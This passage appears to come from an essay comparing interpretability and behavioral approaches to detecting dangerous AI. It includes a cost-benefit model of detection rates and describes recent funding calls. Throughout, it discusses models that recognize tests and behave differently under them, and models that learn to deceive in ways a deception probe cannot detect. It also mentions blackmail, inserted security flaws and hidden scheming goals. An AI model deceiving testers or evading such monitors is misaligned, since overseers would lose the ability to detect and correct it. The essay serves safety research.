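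That figure may differ from the rate in ordinary use, because changing the activations can have side effects. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* notes that several such edits stopped the model from mentioning tests without bringing out the bad behavior. Still, the edit revealed a problem that the ordinary tests had missed, and it didn't require a full explanation of how the model recognizes tests.

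Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team and worked on the Othello experiments, once thought interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. He rejects that view in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025). People who hold it point out that a deceptive model can fake its answers, but they don't apply the same scrutiny to interpretability. Current tools describe activations with errors, and researchers who find no deceptive mechanism may have missed one. Nanda suggests that high reliability might mean a 99.9 percent chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he doubts that either interpretability or behavioral methods will achieve this for superintelligence without a breakthrough.

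Nanda recommends combining many imperfect methods, including behavioral ones. Testers could edit a model's written reasoning so that it seems to have concluded it isn't being tested, or question many copies that can't coordinate their answers. One reader replied that researchers have mostly tried such methods on models they trained for the purpose. Companies work much harder to make their released models seem friendly, so those models' internals may be better evidence than their answers.

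In December 2025, Nanda's team announced that it had given up the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks. It now picks problems that matter for the safety of future systems, finds a version it can measure in today's models, and tries the simplest method first. The team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and gives extra weight to the chance that human-level AI arrives in two to five years. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimated that 30 to 60 people worked full-time on this kind of research.

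The change came partly from disappointment with sparse autoencoders. The team spent much of 2024 making them reconstruct activations more accurately, without learning whether that made them more useful. It had expected probes built on their features to work better on new kinds of input, but they mostly did not. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, concludes that sparse autoencoders are good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but that linear probes and simple edits work better for detecting or changing a concept researchers already have in mind.

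Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, thinks that fully understanding neural networks is worth pursuing. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) compares behavioral tests to debugging by printing a few values at a time. A debugger shows a program's whole state, so a programmer may notice several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that developers who know why a safety method works are more likely to know when it will stop working.

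Gao points to progress on small models. In 2022, researchers explained a simple language task with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, or over 1,500 channels. Gao's team has explained tasks of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. However, the team trained new models to be easy to interpret, so the comparison doesn't show that ordinary models contain such simple circuits. Every existing method for explaining models scores zero on the strictest tests Gao's team can devise.

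A critic replied to Gao that no person could keep all the detail of a large model in mind. Even a perfect answer to one question would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere else in the network that might change the answer. This is a strong objection to the goal of complete understanding, but researchers could find the cause of a particular failure while understanding much less.

Finding the cause matters because simpler methods can fail when developers train against them. If developers train a model until a deception probe stops responding, the model may become honest or learn to deceive in ways the probe can't detect. Supporters of ambitious work hope that a better explanation would let developers correct the cause instead of suppressing the probe's signal. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* adds that full explanations might one day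 guarantee that a model reports its beliefs honestly, while pragmatic work may only improve existing strategies.

The two camps also disagree about how to measure progress. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* warns that researchers who judge their work by performance on tasks will stop trying to understand the model. The DeepMind team answers that a task can test understanding, for example if researchers have to find a small change to a prompt that stops a model from deceiving. This is reasonable as long as the researchers have to predict the result beforehand. If they try hundreds of changes until one works, they may learn very little about why it did.

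### Predicting an agent without running it

*The limited upside of interpretability* (2022) argues that looking inside an advanced AI agent may never be an efficient way to predict what it will do. Astronomers can calculate Earth's position millions of years from now without simulating every step in between, but ecosystems often allow no such shortcut, and the essay argues that complex AI agents probably won't either. If so, the most efficient way to find out what an agent will do in a given environment would be to run it there. As a warning, the essay cites the Human Brain Project, a $1.6 billion attempt to simulate a brain from the bottom up that brought little progress toward a model of how the brain works.

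*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* answers similar doubts by arguing that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because people built them and they are closed and deterministic. But even a simple deterministic program can be impossible to predict without running it. A reader of the 2022 essay gave a better answer, using the chess program AlphaZero as an example. Nobody can predict its moves without running it, but someone who knew roughly how it works could predict that it will win. Many alignment questions, such as whether a model checks for signs that it is being tested, are similarly coarse and don't require predicting every word the model will write.

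According to the essay, coarse predictions are possible but likely to be limited in scope. Its argument also counts against behavioral forecasts, because a test environment never exactly matches the one in which the system will work. And researchers should not test whether an agent would seize control of a data center by giving it a real chance to do so.

### How the options compare

| | Behavioral generalization science | Pragmatic interpretability | Full explanations | Theory of learned representations |
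|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to useful results | Available now | Available now for some tasks | Perhaps ten years, less if AI does the work | Unknown for language models |
| Access needed | Prompts, sometimes fine-tuning | Activations | Weights and activations | Training data and checkpoints |
| Performance against a model that recognizes tests | Weak | Better if researchers can suppress the recognition | Strong in principle | Might help to avoid training such a model |
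| Transfer to new models | Needs new measurements | Methods transfer, probes need refitting | Depends on how much networks share | Good if its assumptions still hold |
| Usefulness for changing training | Finds harmful data by experiment | Can block chosen concepts | Could show what to correct | Could predict the effects of data |

*Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn* describes a trade-off in making research transfer to future AI systems. Researchers can learn a lot by assuming that these systems will closely resemble today's language models, but their results may soon be out of date. If they assume only that future systems will be agents of some kind, they can prove very little. The essay recommends assuming that future systems will be neural networks, and the theory Simon and colleagues want would make roughly the same assumption.

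Pragmatic methods can already change training in some cases. Researchers working with the DeepMind team prevented emergent misalignment without changing the data by removing unwanted concepts from a model's activations during fine-tuning. But they had to know which concepts to remove. A theory might identify the danger before training.

Which option is best depends on how soon dangerous systems arrive and how likely they are to deceive strategically. Suppose behavioral tests would catch 60 percent of dangerous models that don't hide their aims but only 10 percent of those that do. Suppose that a mature science of representations would catch 60 and 50 percent, but has only a probability q of being ready in time. If a share s of dangerous models hide their aims, the expected detection rates are

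behavioral tests: 0.6 − 0.5s,

representations: q(0.6 − 0.1s).

If a tenth of dangerous models hide their aims, work on representations does better only if q is above 93 percent. The threshold falls to 64 percent if half of them do, and to 29 percent if nine-tenths do. The detection rates are invented, but the example shows why people who agree about the methods can still disagree about priorities.

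Pragmatic interpretability looks best when dangerous systems may come soon and are likely to deceive, because full explanations probably won't be ready and ordinary tests may miss the deception. With more time, the case for ambitious work and theory is stronger. Some researchers object to planning around a deadline at all, because Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted how people would use their discoveries. The DeepMind team replies that even long projects usually go faster with frequent tests against reality. AI systems might also do decades of interpretability research in a short time, which would help the slower approaches most, but people would need some way to check the results.

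The formulas compare spending everything on one approach with spending everything on the other, but a combination may do better than either. If two methods each catch half of all dangerous models and their misses are independent, together they catch 75 percent. If both miss the same models, the second method adds nothing. A less accurate method can therefore be worth funding if it fails for different reasons than the first.

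### Mixed designs and funding

Researchers can combine the approaches by using a model's internals to suggest hypotheses and its behavior to test them. For example, a feature might seem to respond to signs that the model is being tested. The DeepMind team regards a researcher's reading of that feature as weaker evidence than a change in behavior, such as more blackmail when researchers edit the activations. Researchers can also start with behavior. If monitoring catches a model inserting a security flaw into important code, interpretability researchers could investigate whether it was confused or meant to do harm.

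*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposes training AI assistants to do much of this work. One part of the assistant compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and another uses only that list to predict the model's behavior and answer questions about it. People can read the list and test the answers. More data and computing power should improve the assistant, but the AI predictors that Karvonen and colleagues tested did no better with tools for reading activations.

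Some recent funding calls define the problem and leave the choice of method open. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, offered grants of up to $5 million in its 2026 call on trustworthy AI. The aims include forecasting misalignment and developing measurements and interventions that generalize, according to Tel Aviv University's *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI RFP* (2026). A smaller pilot program on interpretability offered $300,000 to $1 million for work on detecting deception and making models more truthful. Applicants to the pilot could still propose any relevant technical method or evaluation, according to UC Santa Cruz's *Open call* (2026).

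The UK AI Security Institute makes a more specific request for theory in its *Learning Theory* agenda. It asks whether researchers can forecast when a model will start to scheme, meaning to pursue hidden aims of its own, so that developers can intervene before paying for the rest of the training run. It also asks whether measures of a model's complexity during training can predict sudden changes in its honesty, and whether any measurable statistic can reveal a goal that a model is actively concealing.
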